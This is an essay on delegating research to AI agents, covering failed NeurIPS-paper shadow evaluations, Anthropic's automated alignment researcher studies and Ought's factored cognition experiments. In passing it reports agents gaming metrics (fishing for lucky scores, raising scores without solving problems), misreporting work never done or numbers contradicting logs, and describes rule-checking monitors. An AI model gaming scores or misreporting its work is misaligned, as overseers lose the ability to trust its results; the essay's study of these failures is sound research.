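The researchers had encouraged the agents to use all their credit, but neither spent half of it. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* gives final figures of $1,130 and $1,235. If these are the amounts spent, they match the percentages in the study. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

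GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one at scale and only a few hundred dollars for writing.

Here the agents checked their budgets often and got correct figures, but couldn't act on them. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text how long work takes, and so don't account for an agent's ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. A person with a rejected draft, a free afternoon and $1,800 would know to use the time and money for more work. A delegator may have to tell the agent how to use what remains of its budget, for example by saying that a rejection with more than a day left means starting a new approach.

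### "NeurIPS quality" as an instruction

The most important standard in the study was that the paper had to be good enough for NeurIPS. The agents knew this and had the review form, but the form describes a good paper in phrases like "technically solid", which help only a reader who already knows what solid work looks like in that field.

Some of the reviewers' requests were simple enough to state in a sentence. Africa wrote that the traits should have a principled basis, such as OCEAN (psychologists' standard set of five personality traits) or an earlier paper. Nguyen wanted more real datasets with real shifts. The authors could have asked for real data without giving away their method. In Collins's terms, such requests are relational knowledge.

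The brief also gave only part of the purpose of the Personas paper. In a side note that he said he wouldn't put in a review, Africa wrote that the agent had missed the point of the original, which was partly to create a space of traits that researchers could search or draw from when training future personas. The brief mentioned neither use. His formal complaint was similar. He said the agent never showed that its method could do anything the alternatives couldn't. The brief did include requests for evidence on combining traits and for a test on an untrained behaviour, but the agent had to guess why anybody would want a trait space.

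The agents later received most of the missing criticism from their own AI reviewers, so the evidence above may not mean that the authors should simply have written more.

### Fifteen rounds without an acceptance

Kirgis and colleagues compare the experts' main objections with the agents' last self-reviews, and the two lists largely agree. Africa called the traits hand-picked. The AI reviewer had already said so, and had added that they made for "the friendliest possible case". Nguyen saw a huge leap from a few failed signals to a general claim, and the AI reviewer had similarly noted that failure on six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish that no advantage exists. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision.

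So by the middle of each run, the agent had in writing the standard that had initially been left unstated. It responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats until the paper was at least honest. Africa observed in a progress report that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

One problem was that the AI reviewers listed fatal objections alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also relied on the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. A verdict of "Weak Reject" also suggests a paper that needs repairs, but the experts thought both papers should be thrown out.

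The agents lacked a ranking of the problems by importance. An experienced supervisor reading the same list would tell a student to replace the data and ignore everything else until that was done. Such a ranking is easy to write for a particular draft, but much harder to write in advance for every draft an agent might produce, because the supervisor doesn't know which mistakes the agent will make.

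There is some reason to think the Personas agent would have done better with a ranked list. After scoring 3 out of 10 in its first blind review, it ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had demanded. It later gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned its own main claim. It could evidently act on a specific request, even one that damaged its paper. It did much worse with objections to the whole design, where nobody had told it what to do next.

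The AI reviewers may not be reliable, however. They saw only papers that deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers recognise quality or just reject everything.

### Missing context or missing ability

The study has no run in which the authors told the agent everything they would tell a new colleague, so we don't know how much of the failure a fuller brief would have prevented. The poor choice of data could have come from an incomplete brief or from the agents themselves, since the authors never specified adequate data and the agents didn't replace poor data when reviewers objected to it.

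The failure to backtrack looks more like missing ability. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours, mostly based on small tests, with more than 100 hours left. It never changed course after that. It could have started a subagent whose context didn't include the failed attempts, but it rarely did, though it routinely used subagents for other jobs. More information about tabular models wouldn't obviously have helped.

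Even here the brief was partly to blame. The agent had to produce a paper, with no option to report that it had failed. Nguyen confirmed that the signals it tested don't work, so a short memo listing them would have been accurate and possibly useful to somebody starting on the problem. The demand for a paper may have pushed the agent to inflate that list into a claim that no such detector can exist. (A human researcher in the same position might still have changed course while there was time.)

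The study's coauthors disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to a lack of creativity, and others to faulty reasoning or an early commitment that the agent couldn't abandon. If the problem is early commitment, someone delegating research can start several agents separately and compare their ideas before any of them goes further, but if the agent can't think of a better experiment, she will have to think of it herself.

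The scaffold may also have contributed to the problems. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, one expert argues that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter harness could fix some of the problems. Eight of the twelve coauthors surveyed thought a stronger scaffold might change the outcome. But the researchers had already tried to improve theirs, for example by adding the exploration rule. They also asked Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, to rewrite the scaffold using logs from the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the research agents had done, and the changes didn't address the underlying problems.

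These findings come from two papers and five runs, including two pilots with the model's reasoning switched off. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had his own preferred answer to the question, which could have lowered the scores. But page counts and missing plots don't depend on anyone's preferences, and Nguyen supported his claim of unoriginality by naming the earlier work. The core team is also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. They acknowledge this in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology's essay on the study, and report spending over a hundred hours on the agents' logs. Because reading logs also takes judgement, they have released the reviews and whatever logs they can.

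### Fuller briefs and newer models

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the delegator does spell out the standard. They asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and state the conditions a successful follow-up must meet. The agents received all these conditions, along with the original paper, its code and its data. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them up to five times if they stopped early.

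Nine agents each attempted 15 follow-ups, and none of the 135 submissions met every condition. The logs showed that agents checked their own work leniently, backtracked too little, and narrowed the task without being told to. The same three problems appeared in the shadow evaluations, but an unstated standard can't explain them here.

The score of zero probably makes the agents look worse than they were, because one missed item is enough to fail a submission. The grader was also an AI agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, one of the systems being tested. The study can't show how much the conditions helped, because every agent received them in full. But it suggests that stating a standard is not enough to get work that meets it.

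The honesty of the Opus 4.8 agents didn't carry over to Lee and colleagues' test either. There, 114 submissions failed the integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the logs, even though the instructions included rules against this. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 submissions, while six of the nine agents never passed it, so such failures depend heavily on the model.

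Owen and Bye (2026), who work with the research organisation Epoch AI, went further in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* and supplied the answer. They asked agents to invent a training technique that beats a strong baseline, and compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper. Unlike the NeurIPS questions, this task came with a metric, and agents have beaten human experts on some other tasks that have one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which hadn't seen the paper, achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved none of that gain, and reran near-identical experiments to "fish" for a lucky score.

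Then they gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short of the published result. So did two newer models that had apparently memorised the paper in training. One of them, Fable 5.1, began to implement the human technique but gave up after several negative experiments. The TabPFN agent had dropped its ideas in much the same way, but this technique was known to work. This is only one case, but it suggests that someone delegating a task may need to say how long to persist with an approach, even after naming the right one.

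Progress on benchmarks doesn't seem to have closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with more papers and newer models. They could also run each question twice, once with the original brief and once with an added page on which data the authors would accept, what the authors had already tried and which objections would be fatal to the paper. The difference in scores would show how much the missing context had lowered them.

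## Automated alignment researchers given a measured target

The agents that wrote NeurIPS papers could ask for reviews, but they couldn't measure whether a new draft was closer to an answer. On an outcome-gradable task, the delegator chooses a measure in advance and scores the result by it. She doesn't have to describe good work, and the recipient can check its progress as often as she allows. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme published two studies of such tasks in 2026. In both, agents built on Claude outscored human researchers on problems in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend.

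### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and some of their corrections will be wrong. To study this now, researchers use a small model in place of the people and a larger model in place of the more capable system. The small model labels the training data, with some mistakes, and the larger model learns from those labels. The problem is to find a training method that makes the larger model better than the small one.

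In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Wen and colleagues scored each training method by its performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60 percent of the time, and the student would do so 80 percent of the time if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 65 percent using only the teacher's labels has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student matches its teacher, and a negative PGR means it does worse.

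Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The computing and model use cost about $18,000. With the invented figures above, the humans would have got the student to 64.6 percent and the agents to 79.4 percent.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The humans were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues concede that this made their test set in effect a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods, not to confirm the choice.

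Having a metric doesn't fully explain the result either. The agents that Owen and Bye asked to invent a training technique also had one, and still fell far short of the human technique. But that technique was a recent advance on a strong baseline, whereas the agents here were compared with a week's tuning of older methods.

### Nine vague starting points

The agents' brief was short. They got some background on training and running models, working code for the earlier methods, and tools for submitting predictions, posting findings to a shared forum and exchanging code. The correct labels stayed on a remote server that returned only the PGR. Each agent also got a different, deliberately vague starting point and decided everything else itself. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, one prompt suggested using interpretability tools, which examine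 a model's internal workings, and another suggested reweighting the training data.

Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without the starting points. It improved more slowly and finished lower, though still at almost three times the humans' score. To see why, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), and computed the Shannon entropy of the mix. The entropy is 0 bits if all the agents work in one family and about 3.5 bits if they spread evenly over all eleven. The team without starting points soon concentrated on a few families, while the other team stayed spread out.

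This is perhaps unsurprising, since nine copies of one model with the same brief tend to have the same first idea. A vague phrase was enough to separate them, and the delegator didn't need to know which direction was right. The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Putting those expectations in the brief might have ruled out some of the good ideas. Nguyen, by contrast, had learned from experience that certain signals inside a PFN don't work, and telling his agent this could have saved it most of a day. A delegator who passes on her views about what won't work should therefore say which ones she has tested.

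More detailed direction hurt the agents' performance. In some development runs, agents had to follow a fixed workflow (propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick test, train in full, analyse and repeat), and they did worse than agents with no workflow. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, agents following the workflow went through planning and into full training, whereas agents left to themselves would first run a small experiment to test the assumption. Wen and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent, but they didn't repeat these runs at full scale.

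Wen and colleagues also replaced the vague directions with a large pool of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance, and progress was much worse. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. Agents that were committed to these ideas wasted computing time on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have switched to something else.

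The directions that made results worse told the agents in what order to work and which ideas to try. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether agents do worse when they know more about a task's purpose, its constraints or what the delegator has already tried. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* is therefore too broad when it reports that overly detailed instructions made results worse.

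The finding also seems to conflict with the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues imposed a period of exploration because agents committed too early. Faster feedback may explain the difference. Each training run on the weak-to-strong problem took under two hours and produced a score, so agents quickly found out when an idea was bad. The NeurIPS agents had no such score, and a rule about when to stop exploring was a poor substitute.

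Even on this problem, the agents needed more than the score. Wen and colleagues compare them with an automatic search that keeps and varies ideas according to PGR alone. If a run fails because of one bad setting, the search may drop the whole direction, but an agent can read the training log, fix the setting and try again.

Wen and colleagues also compared three ways for the agents to share findings: a database with keyword search, a remote search service, and copying all the findings into every agent's workspace. Copying worked best. An agent with all the findings in its workspace can come across a useful result that it wouldn't have thought to search for. Copying everything also avoids Collins's problem of mismatched salience. A delegator with a folder of old results should probably hand over the whole folder rather than wait for questions.

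### A briefing, a leaderboard and a memory file

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures of language models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception under pressure, and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and a run lasted up to 48 hours.

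Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the nth root for n benchmarks. A method that closes 0.81 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.25 on another scores 0.45, while the ordinary average would be 0.53. If it closes 0.81 on one and nothing on the other, it scores zero. This scoring favors the kind of fix the researchers wanted, one that works on every benchmark.

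Each agent started from a briefing with five parts:

- a definition of the failure as a specific behaviour to fix
- an explanation of the score, including the general abilities that the model must not lose
- the names of the scored benchmarks, each with the model's current score and a one-line hint
- a note that a further, hidden benchmark would test the result
- hard rules, such as no benchmark data in training and no copying from a stronger model

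In the hallucination task, the model had to stay useful while asserting only what a source document supports. The hint for one benchmark was to answer using only what the passage states.

The briefing left out the benchmarks' test questions and answers and the identity of the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues deliberately named the scored benchmarks because human researchers also know which benchmarks they are trying to improve. None of the briefing's five parts covered what anyone would use the repaired model for. The agents didn't need this information because the researchers had already decided what to measure.

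Before training anything, an agent had to write up its method in a short paper without results. A monitor, also running on Claude, then read the code and rejected any method that broke the rules. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. Missing settings make published papers hard to reproduce, and this check dealt with them before there was a result to publish. The short paper also worked a little like a read-back, because an agent that had misunderstood a rule would reveal it before using any GPU time. However, the monitors could not enforce a standard that nobody had written down.

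Agents started a fresh session for each new method. At the start of a session, the agent read the briefing, the leaderboard and a shared survey of the literature. It also kept a memory file of what it had tried and how each attempt had scored. Results on the forum included the code, so agents could build directly on each other's work. The rules in an agent's context were never more than one iteration old, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had carried theirs through six days of compaction and resets, and had broken some of them.

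Chen and colleagues didn't compare this arrangement with one long session, so it isn't clear how much the memory file helped. A memory file probably works better when there is a metric. A note such as "Method A scored 0.21" is short and hard to garble, and anyone who doubts it can rerun the code. A note that a hypothesis "looked unpromising" doesn't preserve the reasons, and the AI may treat the question as settled in a later session.

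### Thirty ideas from human researchers

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the agents would do better with expert advice. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures.

When the human ideas were scored as finished methods, the agents beat the best of them on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for humans to refine.

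The human ideas didn't help as advice either. The researchers started 30 new runs, each with one human idea, and compared them with 30 runs, on the same failures and models, where the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first and then improve on it, but they could drop it if something else clearly did better after a fair trial. The two groups scored similarly.

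Chen and colleagues point out that this doesn't show human ideas are useless, because both groups had read the same literature. Before every run, four "librarian" agents compiled a survey of short guides, each explaining how to reproduce a published method, including its settings. The experiment tests only whether it matters who picks the direction once an agent has that survey.

The ideas suggest why it didn't matter. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Both write-ups cite some of the same papers. For sycophancy, Anthropic reports that 98 percent of the agents' methods used one published technique. An experienced researcher's first suggestion is often the standard approach in the field, which the survey had already given the agents.

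The researchers also had little else to tell the agents. The benchmarks were public, the models were small and open, and the briefing included the rules. In the deception probe example, by contrast, the delegator knew about a Friday meeting and 400 reserved transcripts that no literature survey would mention. The 30 runs are good evidence that she can leave out her favourite method when the agent has read the field's literature and can measure its own progress, but they provide no evidence that she can leave out the transcripts.

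Restricting the agents' methods reduced how much of the gap they closed. In one set of sycophancy runs, Chen and colleagues allowed only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, but let the agents build the examples however they liked. The best method closed 4.5 percent of the gap, compared with 26.4 percent in the unrestricted run. When the agents could also use a training term that keeps the model close to a chosen teacher's answers (here a frozen copy of itself), they closed 18.7 percent. The team restricted to fine-tuning proposed more methods than any other but finished last. Each figure comes from a single run on one failure, but a delegator who wrote "use standard fine-tuning" out of habit could lose most of the possible gain without being able to tell from the result.

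The researchers also removed parts of the set-up to see which ones the agents needed. With the full set-up, the agents closed 23.3 percent of the sycophancy gap in their first 150 scored methods. Without the forum, they closed 17.1 percent. With the literature survey but no internet access, they closed 29.4 percent, and with neither, 20.7 percent. If these differences are real, the agents benefited from knowing what others had found, both in earlier papers and in the same run, and gained nothing from searching the web once they had the survey. But each condition was run only once, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of a single condition differ by more than these gaps. Losing internet access probably doesn't help an agent, so the 29.4 percent result also suggests that the measurements are noisy.

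### Whether the ideas need to differ

The two studies' findings differ on whether diversity helps. Wen and colleagues found that a team spread over different directions did much better than one that wasn't. Chen and colleagues found that in their ten main runs, the agents' ideas became slightly less varied over time while their scores kept rising, and concluded that broader exploration isn't associated with better performance.

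They also tested it directly on jailbreaks, with seven teams that got no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one, and seven in which each agent got a different one. All three kinds of team finished within each other's margins of error, with the unguided teams slightly ahead. Giving agents different ideas widened the search at first, to 1.9 bits out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. But the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, with nearly all of a team's recent ideas in one family.

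Chance could explain part of the disagreement, since Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind. The agents also ran on different models, and a vague hint leaves an agent freer than a full proposal that it must implement first.

The most likely explanation, though, is that known methods work better in one field than in the other. Jailbreaks and sycophancy have well-known remedies that work, so a team that converges on one and improves it is using its time well. The known methods for weak-to-strong supervision had reached only 0.23, so a team that converged on a familiar family of methods was likely to get stuck.

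The standard approach wasn't always best, even on well-studied failures. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues trained a method only if a judge model rated it surprising. These runs scored higher than the unrestricted run on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. In open-ended conversations, though, the winning surprising method was much safer than the unrestricted winner on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A delegator with several agents can easily give each a different hint, which is most useful when she doubts that the usual methods are good enough.

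### What the score left out

Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' ideas from the chat task and applied them to checking mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic gives the best idea's PGR as 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for that task. The other idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on code, and this dependence was not visible in the PGR from the chat task.

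The results were weaker at production scale. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the best version improved the model by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the untrained student's preferences, and corrects the labels accordingly. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, because they asked the model only for a one-letter answer without letting it reason first.

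According to Wen and colleagues, the method tested in production had a PGR of 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97, although The Decoder describes it as the winning method and Anthropic calls it the most effective one. The production test therefore leaves open whether the best method would have transferred. Wen and colleagues mention that a production team would also care whether a method uses its hardware efficiently and fits its existing systems. The score didn't measure either, and the agents were never told to aim for them, so they can't be said to have failed at them.

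Chen and colleagues' results depended heavily on the choice of measurement. They scored one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, a failure in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the team hadn't seen, it closed 2.0 percent of one gap and widened the other by 11.9 percent. Scoring on several benchmarks together, as in the main runs, worked much better. The top method on each leaderboard also outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

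Because a high score could still mislead, Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model invents difficult conversations for the model under test and a judge rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7, so Petri showed no improvement from the middle to the top. They checked only four methods on each of two failures, and they leave open whether the gains level off.

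The researchers had also written a test for their main constraint, that the model must keep its general abilities. A method failed if the model's score on mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following fell clearly below the original. With samples of 200 or 300 questions, a drop had to reach about 11 to 13 points to count. All ten winning methods passed, although all ten made their models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test rules out a collapse but doesn't show that nothing changed. A delegator who would object to a ten-point drop needs a larger test, or at least a sentence in the brief saying that such a drop is unacceptable.

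Another constraint worked as intended because the researchers knew the field. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In a separate experiment on larger models, Chen and colleagues had agents work on a partly different list of ten failures at once, including self-harm and harassment. They rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but failed this check, and the best version that passed every check reached 21.6. Without the check, they would have picked a less helpful model and recorded it as a much better result.

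In both studies, some agents raised the score without solving the problem. The later study found 39 such attempts among 1,601 methods (2.4 percent). The researchers excluded these attempts from the reported results of both studies.

Letting agents work directly on the model researchers want to align can narrow the gap between the score and its purpose, because the results don't have to transfer from a small model to a large one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Petri supplied both the target and the final score, so the result is weaker evidence about behaviour that Petri doesn't test. Anthropic adds that some failures are too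 rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that nobody checked whether the gains survive further training.

Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes proposing research directions as "the only meaningful role a human played" in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but this overlooks the work of building the measurement. The researchers put substantial effort into their datasets, for example by balancing right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty, and so built their tacit knowledge of what counts as progress into the test before any agent started. The results for the 30 human ideas suggest that agents can already do without human research directions on some problems, and Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations.

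Many alignment problems have no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents' work on hard-to-supervise questions could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone confident in a wrong answer. Even when a metric exists, it may not measure what the task is meant to achieve. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a team at Arcadia Impact describes reading the logs of its own automated runs to learn how failures depend on the choice of task, the metric and what human researchers contribute. Chen and colleagues did some checking in advance, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark, partly to make sure that a bad score reflected the failure they had in mind and not a misunderstanding of the question.

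## Ought's experiments with people who each saw one part of a problem

When nobody can devise a test for a research question, a delegator might still break it into pieces small enough to check one at a time. Factored cognition is the proposal that hard questions in general can be broken up this way, so that workers who each see only a small piece can together answer a question none could answer alone. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, introduced the term and spent several years testing the idea, at first with people.

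Each piece has to be self-contained, so that a worker can solve it without knowing what the whole task is. If the task is a hard physics problem, a worker needn't even know that it involves physics. On most teams, by contrast, everyone usually knows what they are building. The experiments therefore test how much a brief can leave out.

### Why alignment researchers wanted it to work

The idea grew out of Paul Christiano's work on amplification, a way of training AI systems on tasks that people can't judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. People may judge the designs poorly, and evidence of how they turn out takes ten years to arrive. Developers could train a system on something easier to measure, such as user satisfaction, but the system might learn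 to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

In amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, several copies of the current model answer them, and she combines their answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and copies of the improved model help with the next round. She never has to write down what makes an answer good, because her standard shows in how she weighs their answers.

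All of this assumes that a person can get better work out of several copies than out of one. Christiano and colleagues would be satisfied if ten copies together did only 10 percent better than one. They also hoped to handle material too long for anyone to read, such as a hundred-page design document. The person would split the question without reading the whole document, and the pieces would depend on smaller and smaller parts until each needed only an isolated fact.

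Some questions can be split this way. Suppose a table shows where each of 64 positions leads, and the question is which position is 40 steps from position x. If σ stands for one step, then σ⁴⁰(x) = σ²⁰(σ²⁰(x)). One worker follows 20 steps from x, and another follows 20 more from where the first stopped. The second worker needs the table and a starting position, and knowing the purpose of the question wouldn't help.

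Christiano and colleagues trained a model on this task and four others like it, and it learned almost as fast as a model that had the correct answers. But a fixed program split up the tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that the results "don't shed any light" on whether people can split up real tasks.

### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers solve programming puzzles in relay, an idea from Shlegeris. As Goldhaber and Evans (2020) describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, the first player got a Project Euler puzzle that required both mathematical insight and code. One puzzle asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. After ten minutes, a player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the code and a shared document of notes. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the Project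 Euler website could confirm.

The 103 players started 40 puzzles and solved four. This result is less bad than it sounds, because they worked for only 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and one of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the puzzles also never got more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone, so they conclude only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are new to it.

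In a comment on the report, one player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, just reading the puzzle and the notes took the whole ten-minute turn. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a job that didn't require understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also labelled entries in square brackets and struck out what others could skip to make the notes quicker to read, and some spent their turns tidying up.

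The longest relay involved 41 players and close to seven hours of work. It still failed, probably in part because of one wrong line of code. Every later player could see the line in the editor, but finding a bug often required understanding both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. These players had the information but couldn't act on it, whereas nobody had written down a next step for those who opened the ten-page document.

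Goldhaber later said the experiment showed little about factored cognition in general, because the puzzles, the teams or the software could each have been at fault. It was also a loose test of the idea, since every player could see the whole puzzle.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

By 2019, Ought had moved from splitting up the work to splitting up the checking. In an experiment that Ought (2020) reported, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true, or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims, each supported by short quotes from the review. Another expert added quotes that undermined each step.

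The judges never saw the review. Some saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and had to assume that the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step did.

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, with a median estimate of 50 percent for both true and false claims. When the full argument was used, averaging about four steps, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Its accuracy was 69 percent, compared with 51 percent for calling every claim false.

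However, Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the judgements. Under the rule behind those figures, one judge who rated a step well below 23 percent could make the whole claim fail. When the rule instead required about three-quarters of a step's judges to rate it above 50 percent, accuracy was only 59 percent. The results depended heavily on the rule because judges disagreed so much about the same steps. Ought also couldn't tell whether arguments with subclaims did any better than quotes alone.

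The errors are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotes in its favour called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". A judge who sees only these will picture teenagers, but Ebert meant immature adults, and elsewhere in the review one of them turns out to be a college graduate. Ought puts the general pattern in terms of probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quote and t the full text, then

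P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The expert who had to rebut the claim knew it was false but could answer only with quotes of about 200 characters. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases the evidence was spread over the whole review.

In another case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims established that the film was political and that he was glad it was spreading, but not that he was glad because of its politics. He was actually glad about its artistic treatment of history. No quote can show that such a link is missing. Of the nine false claims that passed under the second rule, eight passed partly because judges overlooked missing evidence.

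### A question split in three

The film judges lacked facts that were at least somewhere in the review. In research, the missing context may not exist yet when the delegator splits the question. Suppose the researcher who wants to know whether her deception probe still works after fine-tuning gives three people one question each:

1. What did fine-tuning change about the way the models write?
2. How well does the probe separate honest answers from deceptive ones in the fine-tuned models?
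3. What kinds of deception are likely in customers' conversations?

The second person gets the probe, the models and a standard test set of plain factual lies, and reports an AUC of 0.98. Meanwhile, the first person finds that the models now write in clipped customer-service phrases, and the third finds that the main danger is a model that doesn't mention a product's faults. The test set includes neither the clipped style nor this kind of omission. Kumar found that deception probes can fail badly when the style of the text changes, so the 0.98 is correct for the test set but nearly useless for judging whether the probe will catch deception by these models.

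The second person cannot know that the test set is wrong, because the reasons are in the other two answers. The delegator couldn't have included those reasons in the brief, because nobody had found them yet.

She could have the first and third people finish before the second starts. Amplification allows this, since the copies can work one after another. But then somebody has to read both answers, see that they affect the choice of test set, and rewrite the second question. That person has to understand all three parts, at least roughly.

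### Notes, questions and pointers

The argument against factored cognition generalises from cases like this. To write a self-contained question, the delegator must know which parts of the context matter, and she often finds that out only by doing the work. From early on, Ought had a hard case in mind, a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has built up concepts and habits by solving many easier problems. A stranger with fifteen minutes has none of these, and it isn't clear how anyone would write them down. They are tacit knowledge of the kind Polanyi described, which a better-worded question won't supply.

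Better notes can still help a good deal. Ought proposed letting the rebutting expert explain in their own words, and a sentence of explanation would probably have settled the case of the activists. But Ought hadn't tried this, and the judge would have to rely on an expert's word as well as on quotes. In the relay, a short list of next steps worked better than a full history. Goldhaber and Evans also mention research on people who passed on strategies for using a tool. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, possibly because they stopped experimenting too soon.

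A worker who lacks information could also ask for it. Ought allowed this in its 2019 experiments, where a judge who could read only 650 characters questioned two experts who had read everything, one of whom was trying to mislead. But a worker has to notice a gap before asking about it, and a judge who reads "rich kids" and pictures teenagers has no reason to ask their age. The person with the test set likewise has no reason to ask about a gap they haven't noticed.

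The third remedy is to pass pointers, which are references a worker can open to see the full material. Ought included them in its early designs because a question about a book can't contain the book. With a pointer to the review, a careful judge could have checked who the activists were. Pointers work well when the worker knows what to look for and the answer is in one place. If the evidence is scattered, the worker has to read nearly everything, and the task is no longer small. The relay players could open all the notes and code, and some ran out of time reading them. A pointer also can't lead to a finding that another worker hasn't made yet, or to a standard that the delegator hasn't written down.

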